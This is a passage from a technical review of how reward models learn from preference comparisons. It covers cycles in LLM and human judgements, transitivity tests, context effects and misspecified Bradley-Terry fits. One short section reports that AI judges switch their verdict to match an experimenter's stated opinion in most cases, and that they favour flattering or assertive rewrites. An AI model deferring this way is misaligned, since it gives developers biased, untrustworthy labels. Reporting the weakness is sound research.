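Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, find lower rates of cycles on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. Four language models compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles, judging each pair three times. Each article therefore had 56 triples of summaries. On coherence, one of the four criteria, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but between a third and half of the articles had at least one. Across all four criteria, the share of articles with a cycle reached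 67%.

Gupta and Kumar interpret this as inconsistency that the low average doesn't show. But each article has 56 triples, so at least one cycle is likely even at a low rate. The table's fourth column gives the share of articles that would have a cycle if each triple were independently cyclic with probability equal to the overall rate.

| Judge (coherence) | Cyclic triples | Articles with a cycle | Expected if independent | Most cycles in one article |
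|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% | 8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% | 17 |

Qwen's and Mistral's cycles are clearly concentrated in fewer articles, while Llama's and GPT-4o mini's are spread about as evenly as chance would spread them. Some concentration is inevitable because triples share pairs. In an otherwise perfect ranking of eight summaries, a single mistaken preference for the worst over the best creates six cycles. But a single mistake can't account for the 17 cycles in Mistral's worst article. Coin flips would average 14, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20, so Mistral was no more consistent on that article than a random judge. Gupta and Kumar suggest that cycles gather where the summaries differ only slightly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025)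 varied how far apart three chatbots were in ability and, according to Pokharel and colleagues, likewise found more cycles when they were close. Random variation would also produce more cycles among closely matched options.

Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, counted cycles among chatbots over several questions rather than among responses to one prompt. Each of their 3,600 judge profiles combines one judge's verdicts on seven chatbots of similar ability over five questions, and 1,249 profiles (34.7%) contained at least one cycle. The judge scored every answer separately, so its preferences on any single question follow the scores and cannot be cyclic. Cycles appear only when Liu and colleagues count wins over the five questions. A judge whose ranking of three chatbots rotates from question to question produces a cycle, just as the rotated annotator groups do. Such cycles matter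 for leaderboards that rank chatbots, but a reward model compares responses to the same prompt. Some of the cycles may also be due to chance, since each profile contains 35 triples and only five questions, and Liu and colleagues did not compare their count with the number expected by chance.

Chawla and colleagues do make that comparison, so theirs is the strongest evidence here. They tested seven language models on four sets of 50 items: jokes to rank by funniness, Moral Machine characters, US cities to rank by population, and radioactive isotopes to rank by half-life. Each model compared every pair many times, with four wordings of the instructions and with the two items in both orders.

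Chawla and colleagues test for violations of strong transitivity. They rank the items by Borda score, which is an item's average probability of being preferred to the others. For each triple in that order, they measure how far p₁₃ falls below the larger of p₁₂ and p₂₃. If p₁₃ is 0.60, p₁₂ is 0.70 and p₂₃ is 0.65, the shortfall is 0.10. To see how large the average shortfall would be by chance, they fit a curve in which the preference probability never falls as the gap in Borda score grows, then simulate 1,000 datasets from it, each with the same number of comparisons as the real one.

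The real shortfall was significantly larger than chance would produce in nearly all combinations of model and dataset. Differences in wording and order did not explain this, because every combination Chawla and colleagues report still failed when they repeated the test with both held fixed. The typical excess over chance ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. Gaps in Borda score only approximate gaps in an underlying score, so a slightly wrong curve could produce the smallest excesses, but it is less likely to explain an average shortfall of nine percentage points.

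These results are evidence against every model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise of the same kind, including Bradley-Terry. They do not show that the language models' preferences are cyclic at each moment, because a model may switch among several consistent rankings. Chawla and colleagues make this argument for language models, as Regenwetter and colleagues do for people. A mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and the isotopes. On the factual tasks, the rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st in its main ranking but almost level with New York in two others. Strong transitivity was violated in 13.8% of triples with Denver, compared with 5.7% of triples overall.

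The mixture can't be the whole explanation, because for Gemma 3 12B on jokes, the fit found a single ranking but the transitivity test still rejected any single score. All the AI judges in these studies are weaker than the best current models, so the rates may not apply to the judges that developers use now.

### How many repeated comparisons a test needs

Most statistical tests in this area take transitivity as the null hypothesis. A study with few comparisons will usually fail to reject it even if it is false, so failing to reject it is not evidence that preferences are transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore takes the opposite null hypothesis, that weak transitivity fails. Rejecting it is evidence that the majority preferences form a ranking.

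For each triple the test considers both possible cycles, 1-2-3-1 and its reverse. It adds up the evidence from every pair whose observed majority contradicts the cycle. If a response won a share x of n comparisons, the pair contributes

2n [x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2(1 − x))],

which is zero for an even split and grows as the split becomes more lopsided. The smaller of the two totals is the result for that triple, and the smallest result over all triples must exceed a critical value. For a 5% risk of wrongly declaring preferences transitive, that value is about 4.23, however many items there are. The calculation assumes many comparisons per pair.

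Suppose judges unanimously prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3. Only the last preference contradicts the cycle 1-2-3-1, and with n comparisons per pair it adds 2n log 2, or 1.39n, to the test statistic. Three comparisons per pair give 4.16, just below the critical value, so passing the test takes at least four. The number needed rises steeply when judges disagree. If response 1 wins 75% of its comparisons with response 3, and the other two pairs are at least as clear, passing takes 17 comparisons per pair. It takes 106 at 60% and 423 at 55%.

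Toyoda simulated 3, 10 and 15 items with 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, running each setting 2,000 times. In the hardest case, the test wrongly declared transitivity about 5% of the time, as intended. When every pair in a true ranking had a preference probability of 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65, the test detected the ranking more often with more comparisons and clearer preferences. Fifteen items make 105 pairs, so even 100 comparisons per pair requires 10,500 judgements.

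The test also assumes the comparisons are independent. One person asked the same question 100 times will remember earlier answers, and a language model at temperature zero will mostly give the same answer each time. Using 100 different annotators brings the comparisons closer to independence, but the result then describes the group rather than any one person.

Passing a transitivity test establishes only weak transitivity. The ordered example with probabilities 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75 is weakly transitive but still violates Bradley-Terry. To detect that violation, a developer would have to estimate the cycle sum, which is about 0.60 in this example. By the usual normal approximation, a test at the 5% level needs roughly 330 comparisons per pair to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that sum from zero. For the Condorcet cycle with probabilities of 2/3, the cycle sum is 2.08 and about 25 comparisons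 per pair are enough.

Preference datasets for language models usually have one judgement per pair, which limits Toyoda's statistic to at most 1.39. Such a dataset therefore cannot establish transitivity, however many prompts it has. A cycle rate above 25% could still refute Bradley-Terry, but only if the dataset contains closed loops. A separate check for large violations only is affordable, since 50 prompts with three responses each and 25 votes per pair come to 3,750 judgements. Using a different annotator for each vote would test the pooled preferences, which the reward model has to fit.

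## Evidence that preferences depend on context

A preference depends on context if its probability can change while the prompt and the two responses stay the same. The change could come from the other options on the screen, the wording of the question put to the annotator, the order of the responses or the annotator's instructions. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent these effects because it gives each response to a prompt a single score, whatever the context.

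The harm from a context effect depends on how the developer collects the data. Suppose people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.80 when response 1 is on the left and 0.60 when it is on the right. If the developer randomises the order, position acts as random noise, and the share of comparisons that favour response 1 settles at 0.70. If response 1 is always on the left, the share settles at 0.80, and more comparisons will not correct this bias. If the order varies and the developer records it, one extra term in the choice model can account for position.

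### Other options on the screen

The best-known context effect, the attraction effect, comes from consumer research. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, beers, restaurants and other products, each with two numerical attributes. In the beer example, one six-pack costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, while another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. A third, the decoy, costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40. The decoy is clearly worse than the first beer, but not clearly worse than the second, which costs more. Hardly anyone picks a decoy like this, but adding one added an average of 9.2 percentage points to the share of the option that beats it outright.

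The attraction effect violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and also a weaker condition that *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* calls regularity. Under regularity, adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Every random-utility model satisfies this condition, even one with correlated errors, because a new option can only take choices away from the others. A different error distribution therefore can't explain the effect, and the added option, or decoy, must change how people value the other options.

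In the similarity effect, a new option takes its share mostly from the options it resembles, as "feline" took votes from "cat" in the earlier example. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the compromise effect as extreme options making an intermediate one more attractive. For example, an annotator might find a medium-length answer more appealing when the alternatives are a one-line answer and a three-page one.

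These effects don't always appear. Huber and colleagues had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later without the decoys, and the difference in share was only three points, perhaps because the students remembered their earlier choices. Later studies typically found no attraction effect when people tasted a drink, or judged a hotel room from a photo instead of a number. *Attraction to similar options* reports that 38 people chose the favoured option 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Only seven people had rates significantly different from 50%, and about two of those seven chose the favoured option less than half the time. Reading an answer is probably more like tasting a drink than comparing two numbers, so 9.2 points probably overstates the effect on annotators.

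A third option can't influence annotators who only see two responses. But some developers show four responses and turn the annotator's choice into several pairwise comparisons. If the four are random samples from the same language model, the effects of the other options partly average out. But if one system always contributes a good answer and a worse version of it, the good answer gets an advantage that more data will not remove.

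### A model of the choice set

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, let each option's score depend on the others present. In their context-dependent utility model, every other option z adds an amount u(x,z), positive or negative, to the score of option x. For a set C of options,

P(x chosen from C) = exp(Σ u(x,z)) / Σ_y exp(Σ u(y,z)),

where each inner sum runs over the other members of C.

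*Deviations of rational choice* recounts an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people chose between $6 and a nice pen, and 36% chose the pen. When a plain pen was added to the options, 2% chose it, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46% and the share choosing the money fell from 64% to 52%. The log-odds of the nice pen over the money therefore rose from log(36/64), or −0.58, to log(46/52), or −0.12. The model's extra terms represent this rise by having the plain pen add 0.45 more to the nice pen's score than to the money's.

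The model has n(n−1) − 1 free parameters for n options. With ten options, that is 89 parameters, compared with nine for a model that gives each option a single score and 4,097 for one that allows any choice probabilities in any set. Seshadri and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the estimates shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observed choices, if the data identify the parameters. The error also grows with the number of parameters.

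They applied the model to surveys of travel in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 5,029 choices of how to commute and 3,157 of how to reach a shopping centre. A likelihood-ratio test rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives with a p-value of 10⁻⁷, and the context-dependent model predicted held-out choices better than either a single set of scores or a mixture of several. This is good evidence against fixed scores, but weaker evidence that the options themselves change people's preferences, because the model treats all travellers as one person, and people with different transport options may also have different preferences.

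Seshadri and colleagues also prove that choices from sets of a single size can't identify the parameters. With only pairs, the log-odds of 1 over 2 are u(1,2) − u(2,1), which can take any value for each pair. The model can therefore fit any table of pairwise preferences, including a Condorcet cycle, but the data contain no information about how a third response would change those preferences. For ten responses, observing choices from every pair and every triple is enough to identify the parameters. Language model responses rarely repeat, so a reward model would need to infer the context effects from the text. Zhang and colleagues provide a neural network that infers them from features of each option.

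### Similar answers

Even when people compare only two answers, each answer affects how they judge the other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena and multiplied each pair's score gap by a factor k, set to 1 for unrelated chatbots. The estimate of k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other chatbots implied 60.3%.

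A likely reason is that related chatbots share most strengths and weaknesses, so votes depend on the few remaining differences. Xing's limited-attention model would predict the opposite if people find similar answers harder to tell apart. A developer can model the difference in k, and similarity of wording predicted it fairly well. But correcting for this difference moved no chatbot more than three places on the older leaderboard.

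Two samples from one language model are also near-copies, so the same problem could affect reward models, but the evidence for this is weaker. In human preferences between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimate a k of 1.17 for pairs from the same model, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone. Differences between voters' tastes or between prompts may also explain their Arena result.

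They also tested the similarity effect directly by having four AI judges choose among three answers. When they pooled choices across prompts, replacing an unrelated answer with a near-copy of answer A raised the log-odds of choosing the third answer over A by 0.10. Within prompts, the average rise was only 0.03, with an interval that included zero. Much of the pooled effect may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts, which a reward model with a separate score for each prompt and response can already represent.

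### Choice blindness

Annotators may also fail to recognize their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online to each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses. Immediately after four of these comparisons, Wu showed the person the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain the choice. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

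The experiment swapped the responses after participants had chosen, so it produced no wrong labels. Most participants also did not adopt the swapped response as their own. Only 21% of the explanations matched its content, while 34.5% matched the response the person had chosen, and most of the rest were too vague to match either. The page also showed only one response, which made swaps harder to notice than on a platform that keeps both visible. The result best supports the claim that asking annotators to explain their choices will not reliably expose recording errors.

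In a separate experiment, Wu tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping some in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, then training reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 30% of the labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved with about 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one.

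Much of this shrinkage follows from the Bradley-Terry model itself. If 90% of people prefer one response, flipping 16.3% of labels lowers the observed share to 77% and the log-odds from 2.20 to 1.21. Like the wrong button presses described earlier, such errors are random noise and don't change which response ranks higher if they affect fewer than half the labels. They mainly increase the amount of data needed. For nearly tied responses, a 16.3% flip rate means it takes about 2.2 times as many comparisons to establish which one people prefer.

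Errors that depend on the responses can be worse. Wu also reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. More data with the same errors on small-gap pairs would not help, but the human experiment gives no evidence that annotators make errors in this pattern.

A different weakness of AI judges is that they tend to adopt the experimenter's stated opinion. When Wu told 13 language models that the experimenter thought the response they had rejected was much better, the median model switched to that response in 91.4% of cases. If a judge's instructions reveal what result the developer hopes for, the labels will be biased toward it.

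### Inconsistent ratings

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who rated single items instead of choosing between two. In one dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

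The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. If their inconsistencies were only random noise, removing inconsistent annotators would leave the average rating about the same. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators also flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. More ratings from the same mix of people would not remove the difference between the two halves.

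It is less clear which verdicts are right. Someone who rates almost everything above 90 cannot give two very different ratings, so the scale may make strict annotators look consistent. Filtering could also remove people who sincerely think the prompts are less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and demographic and psychological traits explained little of it. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

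### Comparing two responses or rating one

Ghafouri and colleagues mention an old finding that people may choose A over B but rate B higher. Choices and ratings from the same annotators can therefore show different preferences, so a developer who combines them needs to record whether each label came from a choice or a rating.

Annotators often agree more when they compare items than when they rate them one at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), this was true of experts judging paintings for at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. Higher agreement means less random noise, so fewer judgements are needed for a given precision, but annotators can also agree because they share a bias.

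Comparisons may be more open to such a bias than ratings, at least with AI judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers and rewrote the one a judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons, but its ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 changed order only 9% of the time. The judges were four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for stronger models.

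Ratings may be stable partly because they are insensitive, since a judge that gives every answer a 5 never changes its preference. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested judges on answers that followed instructions equally well, so a tie was the correct verdict. The judges gave equal ratings in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

If assertiveness adds the same bonus to an answer's score in every comparison, the resulting bias fits Bradley-Terry and more comparisons cannot correct it, as with the familiar-format bonus described earlier. A developer who measures assertiveness separately can include it in the choice model and subtract its effect from the reward, provided it varies independently of quality.

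### Summed reward and regret

When people judge a sequence of actions, the developer must also assume how the value of each step enters the comparison. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare two main assumptions. Under the summed-reward model, the log-odds of preferring one path equal the difference between the total rewards along the two paths. Under the regret model, people prefer the path with fewer or smaller mistakes. The regret of a step is

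V(s) − Q(s,a),

where V(s) is the best total reward achievable from situation s, and Q(s,a) is the best total achievable after taking action a there. Adding this up over the steps gives the path's regret, and the log-odds equal the second path's regret minus the first's.

The summed-reward and regret models can predict opposite preferences for the same two paths. In a driving game like the one in their experiments, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose the goal is five moves away. Path A makes two moves away from it and collects a coin on each, for a total of 0. Path B makes two moves towards it, for a total of −2. The summed-reward model predicts a preference for A with probability σ(2), or 0.88. The best achievable total from the start is 45. A driver who takes path B can still finish with 45, but one who takes path A can finish with at most 43.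 The regrets are therefore 0 for B and 2 for A, so the regret model predicts a preference for B with probability 0.88.

Cycle sums can't show whether people judge paths by regret or by summed reward, because both models give every path a single score. If people judge by regret and the developer assumes summed reward, a flexible reward model can still fit the choices perfectly by assigning each step a reward of minus its regret. Those rewards depend on which moves are good on one map, not on the value of coins or the goal, so they may mislead on another map. More comparisons on the first map won't expose the mistake, but using the correct choice model would avoid it. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, earlier research by Knox and others found that regret fits human choices better than summed reward does.

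If a whole chatbot response counts as one action, the distinction disappears because the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. It does matter for conversations with several turns and for agents that carry out long tasks.

### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose instead of changing the choice model. They taught participants the rewards in a driving game, then asked them to compare paths. Some participants saw each path's total reward or regret on screen, and others learned to calculate it. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows the effect on people's choices and on the reward the algorithm learned from them, compared with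 a control group.

| Intervention | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity on screen | choices moved; better reward | choices moved; better reward |
| Train people, same game | choices moved; worse reward | choices moved; better reward |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | choices moved; better reward | no clear change in choices; better reward |
| Reword the question | small move; better reward | no significant move; better reward |

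The on-screen version had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the effect on the reward by inspecting curves, not by a statistical test. In a version of the game with chance events, rewording did not move people significantly towards either of the two models it targeted. The learned reward was worse after participants were trained in summed reward, even though they followed the assumed choice model more closely than the control group did. Closer conformity therefore does not guarantee that the comparisons contain the information needed to recover the reward.

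One objection is that such training changes what is measured and may hide what people value. Suppose a developer trains annotators to judge medical answers only by the number of correct facts. Their choices may become more consistent, with cycle sums closer to zero and a smaller misspecification floor. But if they used to prefer answers that also warned patients about danger, the reward model will no longer learn that preference, however many comparisons it gets.

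Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express their rewards, not the rewards themselves. Their experiments can support this claim because they assigned the rewards and could compare the learned rewards with the assigned ones. Open-ended chatbot answers have no known reward to compare with.

The objection also assumes that people had a settled preference before anyone asked. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever the question makes salient. If so, "Which do you prefer?" is not a neutral question either, and leaving annotators untrained does not protect a pre-existing answer. A developer still has to decide which considerations should count and check that the instructions don't exclude any of them. Consistent labels are not enough for that check, because an annotator could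 always read "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

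## What the fitted reward converges to when the model is wrong

Cycles, context effects and inconsistent annotators can produce preference probabilities that no set of scores reproduces. A reward model trained on such preferences still converges, as comparisons accumulate, to the best-fitting reward, which is the one that minimises the logistic loss with unlimited data. That reward depends on both what people prefer and which pairs the developer collected.

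### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Take one pair of responses, where people prefer the first with probability p and the reward model predicts q. With unlimited data, the average logistic loss on that pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Subtracting the loss of a predictor that knows p gives the excess loss on that pair, which equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

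which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Pukdee and colleagues average this over all pairs, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data, whichever response won. These weights are the comparison distribution, and the weighted average is the overall excess loss. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the true preferences.

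This is a special case of an older result about maximum likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) is the standard reference, and Stanford's lecture note *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) sketches the reasoning. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value, which equals a constant minus the divergence between the truth and the fitted model. Maximising that expected value therefore minimises the divergence, whether or not the model is correct.

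Pukdee and colleagues tested the prediction on 16 artificial items. They started with preferences that fit Bradley-Terry, then changed them so that the model no longer fit but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores, measured against that reward, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did with the original preferences. The average error in the preference probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because even the best-fitting reward gives the wrong probabilities when the model is wrong. With the original preferences, it fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

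When preferences are close to even, the divergence on a pair is about one-eighth of the squared difference between the true and fitted log-odds. For three responses compared equally often, that difference is roughly a third of the cycle sum on each pair, so the misspecification floor is about the squared cycle sum divided by 72. For the Condorcet cycle with probabilities of 2/3, this gives 0.060, close to the exact 0.057. Xing applied the one-eighth rule to votes from Chatbot Arena, where the cyclic part of the log-odds was larger than sampling noise, and predicted the error from giving each chatbot a single score to within about 10%.

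### The target moves with the pairs collected

In that Condorcet cycle, where 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, the best-fitting scores are equal if annotators see all three pairs equally often. Now suppose they hardly ever see 3 against 1, as might happen if a developer compares each new version of a chatbot only with the previous one. The scores then have to fit only the other two pairs, which they can do perfectly with a gap of log 2 between responses 1 and 2 and the same gap between 2 and 3. This puts response 1 above response 3 by 2 log 2, so the reward model predicts that 1 beats 3 with probability 0.80, when the true probability is 0.33.

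The table shows what happens in between, with the remaining comparisons split evenly between the other two pairs.

| Share of comparisons between 3 and 1 | Predicted probability that 1 beats 3 | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| one third | 0.50 | 0.057 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.035 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| almost none | 0.80 | almost 0 |

The excess loss falls while the prediction gets worse, because the pair with the largest error gets less and less weight in the loss. A developer who tests the reward model on fresh comparisons collected in the same way will see an almost perfect fit.

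If annotators rarely compare responses 1 and 2, response 2 gets the highest reward, and the reward model predicts that it beats response 1 with probability 0.80. If they rarely compare responses 2 and 3, response 3 gets the highest reward. The same preferences can therefore put any of the three responses first, depending on which pairs annotators compare.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) considers the common case in which both responses in a comparison are sampled from the same policy. It proves that if the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gives even one pair the wrong probability, some other policy that produces the same responses in different proportions has a different best-fitting reward. Adding comparisons from a newer policy to an old dataset can therefore change the reward that the model converges to. If Bradley-Terry were correct, the proportions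 would affect only how fast the scores converge.

### Equal sampling gives the Borda order

At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. If every pair is equally common, setting the derivative with respect to rᵢ to zero gives, for each response i,

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ,

where both sums run over the other responses. The right-hand side is response i's Borda score (its average win rate) times the number of other responses. The fit therefore reproduces each response's average win rate exactly, even if it gets every individual pair wrong. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.73 on every pair, the fitted probabilities for response 1 were about 0.66 and 0.80, which also average 0.73.

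The fitted scores therefore rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. If response a has a higher fitted score than response b, then a has a higher fitted probability than b of beating any third response, and a higher fitted probability of beating b than b has of beating a. Every term in the sum for a is larger than the matching term for b, so a also has the higher Borda score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this result and shows that it still holds if training adds a penalty on large scores.

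The Borda order can fail to put a response first even when a majority prefers it to each of the others. Suppose people prefer response 1 to 2 with probability 0.55, 1 to 3 with probability 0.55, and 2 to 3 with probability 0.95. Response 1 beats both others, but its two probabilities add up to 1.10, while those of response 2 add up to 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. The best-fitting reward therefore ranks response 2 first and gives it a probability of 0.61 of beating response 1, although the true probability is 0.45. More data makes this reversal more likely. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the fitted reward ranks response 2 above response 1 about three times in four. With 100, it does so more than 99% of the time.

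When all pairs are sampled equally, such a reversal can happen only if preferences violate strong transitivity. Under strong transitivity, a response that beats another head to head also does at least as well against every third response, so the Borda order agrees with the majorities. In this example, response 1 would have to beat response 3 at least 95% of the time. A developer who samples pairs equally and has good evidence of strong transitivity can therefore trust the order of the best-fitting scores, even if the predicted probabilities are wrong.

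Nobody can sample all possible answers to a prompt equally often. When both responses come from one policy, Munos and colleagues show that the fitted model reproduces each response's win rate against that policy. By the same argument as before, it ranks responses by that win rate. In the example, response 1 comes first only if the policy produces response 3 less than one-ninth of the time. As the policy improves and stops producing response 3, newly collected data would reverse the ranking even though people's preferences haven't changed.

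These results assume that the network can adjust each response's score separately. Real networks can't, so the predicted win rates match the observed ones only on average across responses that share a feature. For example, if one feature in the last layer marks bulleted lists, the fit reproduces how often responses with lists beat those without, but it may still be wrong about any particular response.

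### Is the Borda order a mistake?

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which adding a weak option changes the Borda winner. Three of five people rank three colours in the order blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Red wins 7 of the head-to-head votes, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so the Borda order puts red first, even though blue is the majority's first choice. Everyone prefers red to green, but if green were not an option, blue would beat red by three votes to two. By the same mechanism, a developer could change which answer a reward model favours by adding a weak answer to the pool.

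The example with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95 suggests a defence. If each annotator has a consistent ranking, at least half of them rank response 1 first, at least 40% rank it last, and at most 5% rank response 2 last. Response 2 may well be the better choice for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, but a rule that counted only majorities would choose response 1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a more limited defence of the Borda order. Under mild conditions, it matches the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. Average utility here means how much people value a response, averaged over the hidden differences that affect their judgements. Without such an assumption, no method, including another voting rule, can guarantee recovering the order of average utility from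 comparisons alone, because a comparison does not record how strongly someone prefers one response to the other.

The same three probabilities could also come from annotators who would all agree, given enough time, that response 1 is best, in which case the Borda order is wrong. Perhaps response 1 is the most accurate but its advantages are hard to spot, while anyone can see that response 3 is worse than response 2. Xing constructs a reversal of this kind. In every pair, most annotators favour the better response, but they register the difference between the second-best and worst responses ten times as strongly, relative to its true size, as the difference between the best and worst.

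Whether the Borda order is defensible thus depends on why the preferences violate Bradley-Terry. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate the true reward from the effects of attention, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help. A developer could instead give some annotators more time, or help with checking facts, and see whether response 1 then wins more often.

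### What best-of-N data teach

Many developers collect best-of-N data instead of comparing random pairs. They sample N responses from a base model, and a judge picks the best one as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives what a reward model learns from such data, assuming that the judge always picks correctly according to some underlying reward.

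They start with a simplified version in which the rejected response is a separate, independent sample from the base model. The score is then the log of the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions, as for any independent draws. If no single response is common, the score comes to

(N − 1) × log F + a constant,

where F is the share of the base model's responses that are worse than the response in question. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate batch of N, the log-odds of F replace log F. The table gives the resulting score gaps between a poor response (better than 10% of the base model's output), an average one (50%) and a good one (90%).

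| N | Random rejected: poor to average | Random rejected: average to good | Worst rejected: either gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 24.1 | 8.8 | 33.0 |

The ranking is right in every case, but the reward gaps reflect the collection method rather than how strongly people prefer one response to another. Raising N from 4 to 16 multiplies every gap by five, which has the same effect on the ideal RLHF policy as dividing β by five. With random rejected responses, the gap between poor and average responses is also much larger than the gap between average and good ones.

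In actual best-of-N data, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same batch. The better response is the chosen one in every pair, so the loss keeps falling as the score gaps grow, and no finite best-fitting reward exists. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores have a fixed limit, the fitted reward approaches that of the independent version as N grows, and that it converges much faster when the rejected response is the worst of the batch than when it is random. At small N, the size of the gaps depends heavily on that limit, or on whatever else stops the scores from growing during training.

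The target also depends on the base model, because F measures quality relative to that model's output. The gap between two responses widens when the base model produces more responses whose quality falls between theirs. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with N = 4 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers. Oversampling low-scoring responses made the reward model more accurate, while oversampling high-scoring ones made it much less accurate. They attribute the improvement to mediocre responses that lie between the harmful and the acceptable ones. A large N also slows learning about middling responses, because the data then contain few comparisons between two of them.

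In all these results, a correct ranking exists only if the judge has one. If the judge's preferences among the N responses form a cycle, no response is the best, and the judge's pick may depend on the order of the comparisons.

### Near-certain preferences

Two reward models can fit the collected pairs almost equally well and still disagree about a pair that nobody compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that this problem is worst when some preferences are close to unanimous. Suppose people prefer response 1 to 2 with probability 0.99 and response 2 to 3 with probability 0.02. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, so response 1 should beat response 3 with probability 0.67. If training produces 0.98 for the first pair instead of 0.99, the prediction for 1 against 3 drops to 0.50. If training produces 0.9999,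 the prediction rises to 0.995. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for this last case, but their formula gives 0.995.)

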